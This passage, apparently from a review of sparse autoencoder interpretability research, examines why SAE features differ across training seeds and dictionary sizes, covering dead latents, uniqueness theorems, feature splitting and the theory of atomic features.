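Dead latents explain at least part of Song and colleagues' contrary result. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including latents that never fire. These dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so training does little to align their directions with those of latents in another run. Song and colleagues found many pairs of latents with similarities near zero in their L1 SAEs and attributed them to dead latents, which were rarer in their TopK SAEs. Suppose 45% of a dictionary's latents are dead and match at 0.1, while the rest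 match at 0.78. The PW-MCC is then 0.47, the same as their L1 score, even though the working latents are nearly as consistent as their TopK dictionary.

Researchers handle dead latents differently. Gerasimov and colleagues added a term to the training loss to reactivate them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* filters them out, counting a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. A score for living latents measures something different from a score for the whole dictionary, and the gap between the two will be largest for the SAE types with the most dead latents.

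The scores also depend on the choice of settings. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues reported the setting with the highest PW-MCC, and they did not match the types on sparsity. On Pythia 160M, these settings were the smallest k and the strongest L1 penalty they tried, so both types might have scored higher outside the tested range.

Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B probably had far more active latents than their TopK SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer and recorded about 1,290 active latents at a penalty of 0.012 and 914 at 0.015. Song and colleagues' best L1 setting had a penalty of 0.03, for which a rough extrapolation suggests about 300 active latents, compared with 80 for their TopK SAE. Since overlap usually falls as more latents become active, this would put L1 at a disadvantage. Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAEs had only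 62 and 91 active latents.

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, L1 SAEs also had more strictly shared latents than BatchTopK SAEs. At 50 million tokens, the L1 SAEs shared 47% of their latents with the reference, compared with 29% for BatchTopK, although starting from the same weights may have affected the two types differently.

The evidence suggests that the living latents of an L1 SAE are more reproducible than those of a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. A more direct test would compare only living latents, at equal explained variance, on the models that Song and colleagues used. Any ranking may still depend on the model, since JumpReLU's PW-MCC was 0.49 on Pythia 160M but 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B, where it came second.

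### How "30% shared" and "0.80 consistent" can both be true

Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents that pass a strict test (30%), while Song and colleagues report the average similarity across all latents (0.80), including those that would fail that test.

Suppose two dictionaries have ten latents each. Three pairs have encoder and decoder cosines of 0.95. The other seven have decoder cosines of 0.74 and encoder cosines of 0.60. The PW-MCC, which uses only the decoder, is (3 × 0.95 + 7 × 0.74)/10, or 0.80. Under the strict definition, only three of the ten latents are shared, because the encoder cosines of the other seven are too low. All ten would be shared if only the decoder cosines counted.

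Measures of overlap can differ just as much for a single pair of real dictionaries. When Ghosh and colleagues compared their 5-million-token BatchTopK SAE with the reference, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents. The average decoder cosine was 0.45, and only 2% of latents were shared under the strict definition.

Song and colleagues' dictionaries did overlap more, so the choice of measure explains only part of the difference. About 83% of the matched pairs in their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M had a cosine similarity above 0.58. These SAEs had 16,384 latents, an eighth as many as the Llama dictionaries, and a k of only 20. Smaller dictionaries and lower k both tend to increase overlap.

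A high PW-MCC can mislead an auditor who wants to reuse labels. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label both latents in a sample of matched pairs and rate the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, but pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the sum used to compute PW-MCC, even though its two latents will often have different labels.

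### Larger models and outliers

Paulo and Belrose increased the size of the dictionary along with the size of the model, so the 30% on Llama 3 8B doesn't show whether model size alone makes dictionaries less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a larger share of latents was stable on Gemma 2 2B than on the smaller GPT-2. Across three layers and three dictionary sizes, 48% to 68% of Gemma 2 2B's latents were stable and at most 4% were unstable. On GPT-2, 34% to 48% were stable.

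*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of features were reproducible across three seeds in a 14.5-million-parameter model of patient records. It suggests that the model's small size and narrow vocabulary are responsible. The size explanation conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller models tend to share more features across seeds.

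The lowest figures come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies how removing some of a model's weights affects its features. As a baseline, it compares SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine above 0.7. The paper describes such low rates as expected for TopK SAEs with large dictionaries, which here had eight times as many latents as activation dimensions. This explanation fits poorly with Paulo and Belrose's result on Llama 3 8B, where dictionaries with 32 times as many latents as dimensions still shared 30%. Short training is a more plausible cause, since Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE matched its reference at a similarly low rate after 5 million tokens.

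None of these studies repeats SAE training on a frontier chat model, for which a dictionary can hold millions of latents. One-to-one matching would be difficult at that size, since EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,072 latents. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less computation, but it still requires training the large dictionary at least twice.

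## Why do independent training runs settle on different features?

Two training runs are guaranteed to learn the same features only if one dictionary fits the activations better than every other and training always finds it. Neither condition holds in general. Mathematicians who study dictionary learning, the older field behind SAEs, have worked out conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique, but real SAEs violate them in several ways. Some of these violations leave one run without information that another has, while others only change how the runs divide the same information among their features.

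### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Call the list of latent activations on one input its code, and call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. A dictionary A satisfies the spark condition at sparsity k if two different k-sparse codes, f and f′, never give the same reconstruction:

$$A f = A f' \;\Longrightarrow\; f = f'.$$

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. Different k-sparse codes always give different reconstructions exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same reconstruction, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would reconstruct to zero, so the directions at those entries would be linearly dependent and the spark would be at most 2k.

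In the two-neuron layer described earlier, the directions for citations, Korean text and HTTP requests were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Any two are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. This makes every code unique when k = 1, but unique codes for k = 2 would require a spark greater than 4. For example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) is ambiguous because it could be a citation in Korean or a single HTTP request.

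A classical theorem, which Song and colleagues adapt, extends this from codes to whole dictionaries. Suppose that two dictionaries of d latents, A and A′, both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the same data exactly, with k-sparse codes F and F′. If the data contain enough different combinations of features, then

$$A' = A P D, \qquad F' = D^{-1} P^{\top} F,$$

where P only renumbers the latents and D only rescales them. The two runs would have found the same features. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions. They tested the idea on synthetic data with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right number of latents. TopK scored 0.97 for recovering the true directions, and L1 scored 0.63.

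Real SAEs break most of the theorem's assumptions:

- **Exact sparsity.** TopK guarantees that at most k latents fire, but not that the model represents at most k concepts on each token. An L1 SAE has no fixed limit at all.
- **Exact reconstruction.** The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues left about 11% of the variance unexplained at k = 64, and two runs can leave out different parts.
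- **Rich data.** The theorem uses a set of k·C(d, k)² codes, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of d. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, that is about 10³⁶³ codes, while training runs use billions of tokens. Fewer can be enough, though. The synthetic test above would need 940,800 codes by this formula, and it worked with 50,000.
- **Matching size.** The dictionary must have as many latents as there are features, and nobody knows that number for a language model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a version that does not need the number, but it still assumes nearly orthogonal features and a limit on how many occur at once.

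The spark condition is hard to check. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no practical method is known for large dictionaries. The condition is also easy to meet in high dimensions. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost surely have a spark of 769, far above the 128 that k = 64 requires. But once some reconstruction error is allowed, nearly dependent directions cause almost as much ambiguity as dependent ones.

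In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two runs will have similar dictionaries and similar codes under three conditions. First, for any two inputs, the latents that fire on either one must have directions close to orthogonal to one another. Second, concepts must occur in varied combinations, because no amount of data can separate two concepts that always appear together. Third, reconstruction error must be low but need not be zero, and the difference between the runs shrinks to zero as the error does.

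Nelson and colleagues also identify two obstacles in the design of ordinary SAEs. The first is that latent activations cannot be negative, so a dictionary often spends two latents on opposite directions, which the standard theory does not handle well. The second is that the encoder is too simple. Song and colleagues' argument for TopK assumes that the encoder can recover every k-sparse code exactly from its reconstruction. A single linear layer followed by TopK cannot do this when k is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. Each encoder row would have to be at right angles to every other latent's decoder direction, and there are not enough dimensions for that. The argument therefore describes only a tendency in real TopK SAEs.

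Even when two encoders share a dictionary, they can activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two such encoders can reconstruct equally well. They found a similar mismatch between two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. Matched latents had an average decoder cosine of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 latents that each SAE activated on a token corresponded.

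The strongest guarantee for SAEs themselves applies to an extreme case. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best solution is unique and correct when the number of latents matches the number of features, no two feature directions have a positive cosine, and features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. The paper also shows how recovery can fail outside these conditions. If two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, they nearly cancel, so an SAE with the correct directions assigns 0.2 to the first and zero to the second. A language model represents many concepts on each token, so the guarantee has little relevance to real dictionaries.

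### Training can stop at different solutions

Even if one dictionary is best, training may not reach it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example of an SAE with two latents and two features, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The ideal SAE gives each feature its own latent and has zero loss. Suppose instead that the first latent fires for both features and the second is dead. The first latent then reconstructs both features as (0.5, 0.5), for a total loss of 1. Changing only the first latent's encoder or only its decoder does not reduce the loss, and the dead latent receives no gradient.

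The same example shows how the seed can matter. With the second latent dead, the first can point anywhere between the two features, and the loss is exactly 1 as long as its encoder points the same way. Two runs could therefore stop at different mixtures of the two features. Each would lose information, because its one working latent cannot fully separate them.

Tang and colleagues prove that such sticking points are common. The loss has one for every grouping of the features that some encoder can produce, provided each group has one latent and at least one group contains several features. However, the proof uses an approximation that treats features one at a time, which is accurate only for very rare features. It also defines a sticking point as a place where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not help. Real training changes both at once, so it may escape these points.

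Their experiments suggest that getting stuck during training makes the result worse but does not ruin it. On Llama 3.1 8B, resetting dead latents led to a lower final loss than ordinary training, so the ordinary run had probably got stuck at a worse solution. On synthetic data with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents still recovered 85% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

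A better encoder does not always make runs agree more closely. Nelson and colleagues replaced the linear encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. On synthetic data, with their other changes already in place, this made runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia 160M, the same replacement cut the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148 but lowered the average cosine between matched latents from 0.86 to 0.80. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of training the new encoder. Alternatively, real activations, unlike the synthetic data, may have no single best sparse description for the runs to find.

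A wide enough dictionary would have no bad local optima, but it would be impractically large. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, rewrites the L1 problem so that every local optimum is also a global one. This requires at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion tokens. As a dictionary approaches this size, each separate direction in the data gets its own latent, so the dictionary becomes more like a catalogue of the training data than a list of concepts.

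### Too many latents for some concepts and too few for others

Spare latents make runs disagree even when a dictionary recovers the true directions well. In the earlier synthetic test, which used 160 latents for 80 true directions, recovery was 0.95 but agreement between runs was 0.77. When Song and colleagues trained 160 latents on only 40 true directions, similarity to the true directions stayed high well past the 40 best-matching latents, so several latents were representing each direction.

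Part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 arises because the recovery score averages the 80 best matches, while the agreement score averages all 160 latents. If 80 latents agreed at 0.94 and the 80 spare ones at 0.60, the overall agreement would be 0.77. In that case, both runs would have found nearly everything and would differ mainly in their spare latents.

When there are too few latents, each run has to leave some features out. Song and colleagues trained 80 latents on 800 true directions and got 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a near-identical test with 20-dimensional activations gave 0.74 and 0.62, and by a rough calculation, random directions in 20 dimensions would already score about 0.67 and 0.5. The test supports the idea that a shortage of latents harms both recovery and agreement, but real dictionaries have far more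 dimensions, so their scores could be quite different.

Both problems can occur in one dictionary, because some concepts are much more common than others. Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten groups of 80 and made each group's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. They trained 80 latents on the data. The number of latents per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common group would get about 36 latents, and the rarest group, which is a tenth as common, would get fewer than two.

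With so few latents for 80 features, small differences between runs can determine which rare features a dictionary represents. A common group can have the opposite problem, with more latents than features. In a larger simulation, with 400,000 true features and 1,000 latents, Song and colleagues found latents that fired more often were more similar across runs, as they are in real dictionaries. But this relationship nearly disappeared in the ten-group simulation when the researchers made the frequencies most unequal, so rarity probably isn't the whole explanation.

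### Different latents for the same subspace

Two dictionaries can also have no latents in common even when neither misses anything. Suppose that part of a model's activity lies in a plane, spread evenly in all directions. One run learns three latents in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane from at most two latents. For a point at 30 degrees with length 1, both runs use activations of about 1.15 and 0.58. A point at 0 degrees needs fewer latents and less total activation in the first run, and the reverse is true at 60 degrees. These differences cancel out over the whole circle, so neither an L1 penalty nor TopK favors either set.

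The nearest latents in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.7, all six latents are orphans. PW-MCC makes the opposite mistake. Because it ignores sign, it would pair each latent with the one pointing in exactly the opposite direction and give a perfect score of 1. Comparing the planes themselves would show that the two dictionaries cover the same space.

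Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy using effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the directions spread across them. The unstable latents occupied 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large samples of stable latents. The main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run accounted for the unstable latents in another run almost as well as for those in the first. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run worked nearly as well on other runs.

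The unstable latents therefore come from a subspace that is partly reproducible across runs. But this subspace has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions, and one that large would capture about 60% of the squared length of a random direction. So the close match between runs is more informative for the first few dimensions than for the subspace as a whole.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace alone could make latents unstable. They built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 true features, of which 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The plane itself was more similar across runs than chance would predict.

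Rotation within the plane does not easily explain a figure as low as 25%. A cosine threshold of 0.7 accepts any latent within about 46 degrees on either side of a given direction, which is a quarter of the circle. Even one randomly placed latent would match that direction 25% of the time, and three evenly spaced latents would match it about 76% of the time. The SAEs probably put very few latents in the plane or tilted them towards other features.

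Gerasimov and colleagues use a synthetic model to show that a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable latents, but they do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Several dictionaries can describe the same subspace equally well, but this doesn't explain why a model would need a subspace for a single concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose that many concepts vary continuously and lie on curved lines or surfaces, called manifolds, instead of along single directions. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the days of the week form a loop and that colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving an activation along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, which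 suggests that the model uses the shape and that it isn't just a by-product of how the researchers plotted the data.

An SAE can represent a surface in several ways. In compact capture, a few latents span the space that contains the surface, and the same few fire at every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the surface, and the latents rarely fire together. Dilution falls between the two. Many latents with overlapping ranges fire together, but no small group accounts for the whole surface. Bhalla and colleagues call both shattering and dilution tiling.

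When latents tile a feature, the random seed can affect which part each latent covers. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero. One run might learn a latent for Friday and Saturday, while another learns one for Saturday and Sunday. The centres of these pairs are about 51 degrees apart, so the latents have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and count as unmatched. Both latents could have accurate labels, but someone who saw only one dictionary might conclude that the model has a special concept for that particular pair of days.

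Bhalla and colleagues examined five types of SAE on Llama, keeping only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each surface, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of the remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving until they had used many more latents than the surface has dimensions, which is the pattern of dilution. On the surface for years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

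Sparsity affects which form appears. The researchers also trained SAEs on synthetic mixtures of 48 known surfaces, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Compact capture was best when about four latents could fire on each input. The SAEs broke the surfaces up when fewer could fire and diluted them when more could. The SAEs on Llama allowed 64 to 256 latents to fire on each input.

This account fits the instability between seeds, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments on Llama compare types of SAE, not seeds, and Bhalla and colleagues infer from the geometry that different runs could produce different tilings. They also say it is an open question whether real representations are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense. A more direct test would train SAEs from several seeds and check whether their orphans cover the same surfaces in different pieces.

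Comparing directions would not be enough to find those pieces, since latents that cover different parts of one surface can point in very different directions. In a test on colours, days and temperature, cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to group the latents correctly. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked much better.

### Is an orphan missing from the other run, or only divided differently?

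An orphan may be a recombination of latents in the other dictionary, which can be tested by checking whether several of those latents together do what the orphan does. If they do, the other run has learned the same information but divided it differently among its latents. Li's combinations of latents rarely did so, which is evidence against the idea that most orphans are simple recombinations, at least in image models. However, a sum of a few latents might miss a concept that another run has spread over many.

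The two possibilities can also occur together. In their synthetic model, Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which only one unstable latent fired and added that latent's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction error. Clustering the results partly recovered the true features in the plane. The activations still contained those features, but the SAE had split them between an unstable latent and the error. The method relied on knowing how many features were in the plane. Retraining the encoder with the improved directions held fixed did not improve reconstruction.

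Another clue is that the share of orphans in Paulo and Belrose's runs seemed to level off above zero as they added more seeds. If orphans came from a fixed list of missing features, enough runs should eventually turn up the whole list, although a long tail of rare features could require a very large number of runs. A shared subspace with hundreds of dimensions contains a vast number of directions that do not match one another, so new runs could keep producing orphans without revealing anything new about the model.

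## What happens to features when the dictionary is larger or trained on other text?

A dictionary's size and training text both affect the features it learns. Bricken and colleagues showed the effect of size by training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer language model. The smallest had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-latent dictionary had one latent that fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and a third on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The researchers called this feature splitting.

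The split matched a real difference in the model's predictions. Adjacent digits usually share one token, so a second digit token rarely follows the first, and the digit latent promoted digits as the next token much less. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal list of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize the same list more coarsely.

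Anthropic later trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Other latents in the larger dictionaries seemed to have no counterpart in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues cite the latents for individual chemical elements, which a larger dictionary had and a smaller one lacked.

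### Splitting, new information and composition

In splitting, several narrow latents divide up the cases that one broad latent used to cover. A larger dictionary can also capture information that the smaller one missed, for example about chemical elements. In composition, one latent represents two concepts that previously had separate latents.

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with inputs that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe them all, but a dictionary of nine can give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square".

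Suppose that each colour and shape has its own direction, that these directions are at right angles, and that every concept present has a strength of 1. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs a blue square exactly with two latents, each with an activation of 1. In the nine-latent dictionary, the blue-square latent points halfway between the two directions and reconstructs the square exactly on its own, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The larger dictionary halves the number of active latents and cuts the sum of activations from 2 to 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is lower even if colour and shape are completely independent. It no longer has a latent for "blue", so to someone looking only for that latent, it would appear to have split into three.

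The saving shrinks or disappears when the strengths vary. If blue has a strength of 1 and square 0.5, the best the blue-square latent can do is reconstruct both at 0.75, with a squared error of 0.125. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring shrinkage, the loss is 0.15 for the two separate latents and 0.23 for the combined one.

A larger dictionary can lower its loss without finding anything new. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents. It also describes a task in which GPT-2 small must work out which of two named people receives something, where at least ten latents split a single binary property concerning position among them. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets barely overlapped.

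Splitting can also use up latents that rare features need. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features:

$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\ldots}\;\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N.$$

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the error that remains on it when it has nᵢ latents. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Real dictionaries violate these assumptions.

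Suppose a curved feature, such as colour, occurs on 10% of tokens and has an error of 1/n when n latents cover it. A rare feature occurs on 0.1% of tokens and has an error of 1, which a single latent would remove. Giving the rare feature that latent lowers the average loss by 0.001. Giving colour a tenth latent lowers it by 0.1 × (1/9 − 1/10), or about 0.0011, so colour gets ten latents before the rare feature gets one.

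Whether a comparison detects a split depends on the measure. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses a clean split, in which the new latents keep the old latent's decoder direction and divide its inputs between them. The cosine between a new latent's activations and the old one's is the square root of the new latent's share of the old one's energy (its summed squared activation). In a split into three equal parts, each new latent scores only 0.58, below the usual 0.7 threshold, so the old latent appears to have no match when activations are compared, even though all three new decoder directions match it perfectly.

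### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a way to separate new information from finer versions of old features. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the size from 768 to 98,304 latents, each on 300 million tokens of web text. They then added individual latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it novel. If the reconstruction got worse, the combined dictionary was probably representing the same thing twice, and they called the latent a reconstruction latent.

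Testing every combination of latents wasn't feasible, so decoder cosine was used as a shortcut. On GPT-2, latents whose closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to help, and those above 0.7 tended to hurt. On two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the threshold was 0.4. A latent with a closest cosine of 0.5 would therefore count as novel on GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent on Gemma Scope.

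Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's average squared error was 3.29 where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error differed less, at 2.52 where the latent fired and 2.23 elsewhere.

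Adding all the novel latents to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the smallest dictionary's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest came from swapping groups of related latents for their counterparts in the larger dictionary. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, which fits the idea that larger dictionaries describe the same content with fewer, more specific latents.

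A change of seed alone could have made many of these latents appear novel. The researchers checked this by comparing dictionaries of the same size, and 94% of the latents had a close counterpart. Seeds therefore explain only a small part of the 43% that were novel.

### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to several latents in the smaller ones, as a "blue square" latent would be to both "blue" and "square". To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which takes the decoder directions of another SAE as input instead of activation vectors and learns to reconstruct each one from a few "meta-latents". For a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, they used a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active per direction.

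A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, and a general meta-latent for actions. To test whether such lists were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

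The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these lists leave out much of what distinguishes one direction from another. The Einstein latent could include something specific to Einstein that no general meta-latent captures. The decomposition also describes the geometry of the dictionary, and does not show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

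Many meta-latents closely matched latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with their closest matches from an SAE of similar size made the meta-SAE only slightly worse, so latents in the large dictionary can be approximated as sums of latents from a small one.

The researchers concluded from the novel latents that small dictionaries are incomplete, and from the meta-SAEs that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic. In their view, no single size gives a canonical list of features, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their tests gave no general rule for choosing a size. The best size for classifying text with a single latent depended on the dataset, and larger dictionaries generally did worse at removing one concept without disturbing others. The researchers note that they studied only two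 language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed list of true features, which they call atoms, could produce much of this variation. They assume that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K of M atoms, and that the atoms' directions differ enough for the representation to determine which atoms are active.

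Their first theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that also describes every representation exactly. Such a dictionary must allow at least K latents to be active at once. If it has fewer than M latents, it needs at least 2K active latents for some inputs. If it has M latents and allows at most K to be active at once, it is the same dictionary with its latents renumbered.

The theorem requires that the strengths of the active atoms vary freely. The coloured-shapes example does not meet this condition, because blue and square always have equal strength and a single direction can represent both. The nine-latent dictionary can therefore use one latent per input where the atoms use two, without contradicting the theorem. How far the theorem applies to a real model depends partly on how independently the strengths of its features vary.

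The main result, which they call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atom. Sort the atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active. A dictionary of m latents recovers atom i, in both direction and firing, whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms after the first m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test. Common atoms should therefore appear in small dictionaries and stay in larger ones, while rarer atoms join them.

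The proof also assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every input, that their strengths cover the whole range of combinations, and that no atom is active only when a particular other atom is. It further assumes that the dictionary uses the correct limit K and has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible.

Even then, the guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to the power −α, with α above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed grows with dictionary size m in proportion to m^(1−1/α). With α = 2 and a constant of 1, that would be 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 in one of 131,072. The theory predicts that some latents will persist, but a large persistent share would far exceed the guarantee. The formula also does not cover α = 1, which Song and colleagues used to imitate word frequencies. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered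 far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

A third theorem allows hierarchies, in which a general atom is always active when a more specific one is. Under this theorem, a large enough dictionary will have latents that fire on the same inputs as the general atom and others that do so for each specific atom. The theorem guarantees only which inputs the latents fire on, because their directions are no longer unique.

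Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both unless their directions are identical. It has mutually exclusive categories instead, either because "dog" is split into narrower latents or because "dog" no longer fires on labradors and only "labrador" does.

The two results are compatible because the objectives differ. An L1 penalty grows with total activation, so merging "dog" and "labrador" into one latent always reduces it. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents. If the limit allows both latents to be active, merging them doesn't help meet it and makes it harder to reproduce the two features' strengths when they vary independently.

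### Do features survive in every larger dictionary?

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually for search or comparison. They used about 90 million texts and nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They raised k with dictionary size, from 32 for sizes up to 4,096 to 64 for the next three and 128 for the largest two.

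A latent counted as persistent if one-to-one matching gave it a partner with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing activations instead of decoder directions lowered the figures to 59.7% and 66.4%.

Other sizes did less well. The table gives results for the Gemini model and the share of latents that had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained with a different seed. For the last column, the researchers retrained the smaller dictionary with k = 128 but compared it with the same larger dictionaries.

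| Latents | Matched with a new seed | Persistent, original k | Persistent, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At 32,768 latents, changing only the seed loses almost as many latents as moving to the two larger sizes, so most of the apparent effect of size there could be variation between training runs. At 512 latents, runs with different seeds agree closely, but many of the latents they share are missing from larger dictionaries. Agreement between seeds is therefore poor evidence that a feature will survive a change of size.

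Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. For the three largest sizes that could be tested, a random persistent latent was more common than a random non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

These percentages are shares of the smaller dictionary. The 2,974 persistent Gemini latents make up 73% of its 4,096 latents but would make up only 2.3% of the 131,072 in the larger dictionary. A latent picked at random from the larger dictionary will usually have no counterpart in the smaller one.

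### Parents that vanish and return

The theory predicts that a general latent can split as the dictionary grows and then return in a much larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues explain this with atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and they call mixtures of atoms molecules. With one latent for all three atoms, the dictionary learns a mixture that fires for every pet. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent fires for all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent, so a latent for "pet" can return.

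They looked for this pattern in three hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold that identified it best on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Average performance was highest at one of the two largest sizes for every level of every hierarchy. (For cities, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no dictionary could reliably detect the continent from the name alone.)

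Words beginning with "a" showed the predicted dip. The table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" fired, for four of the two-letter beginnings.

| Latents | k | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
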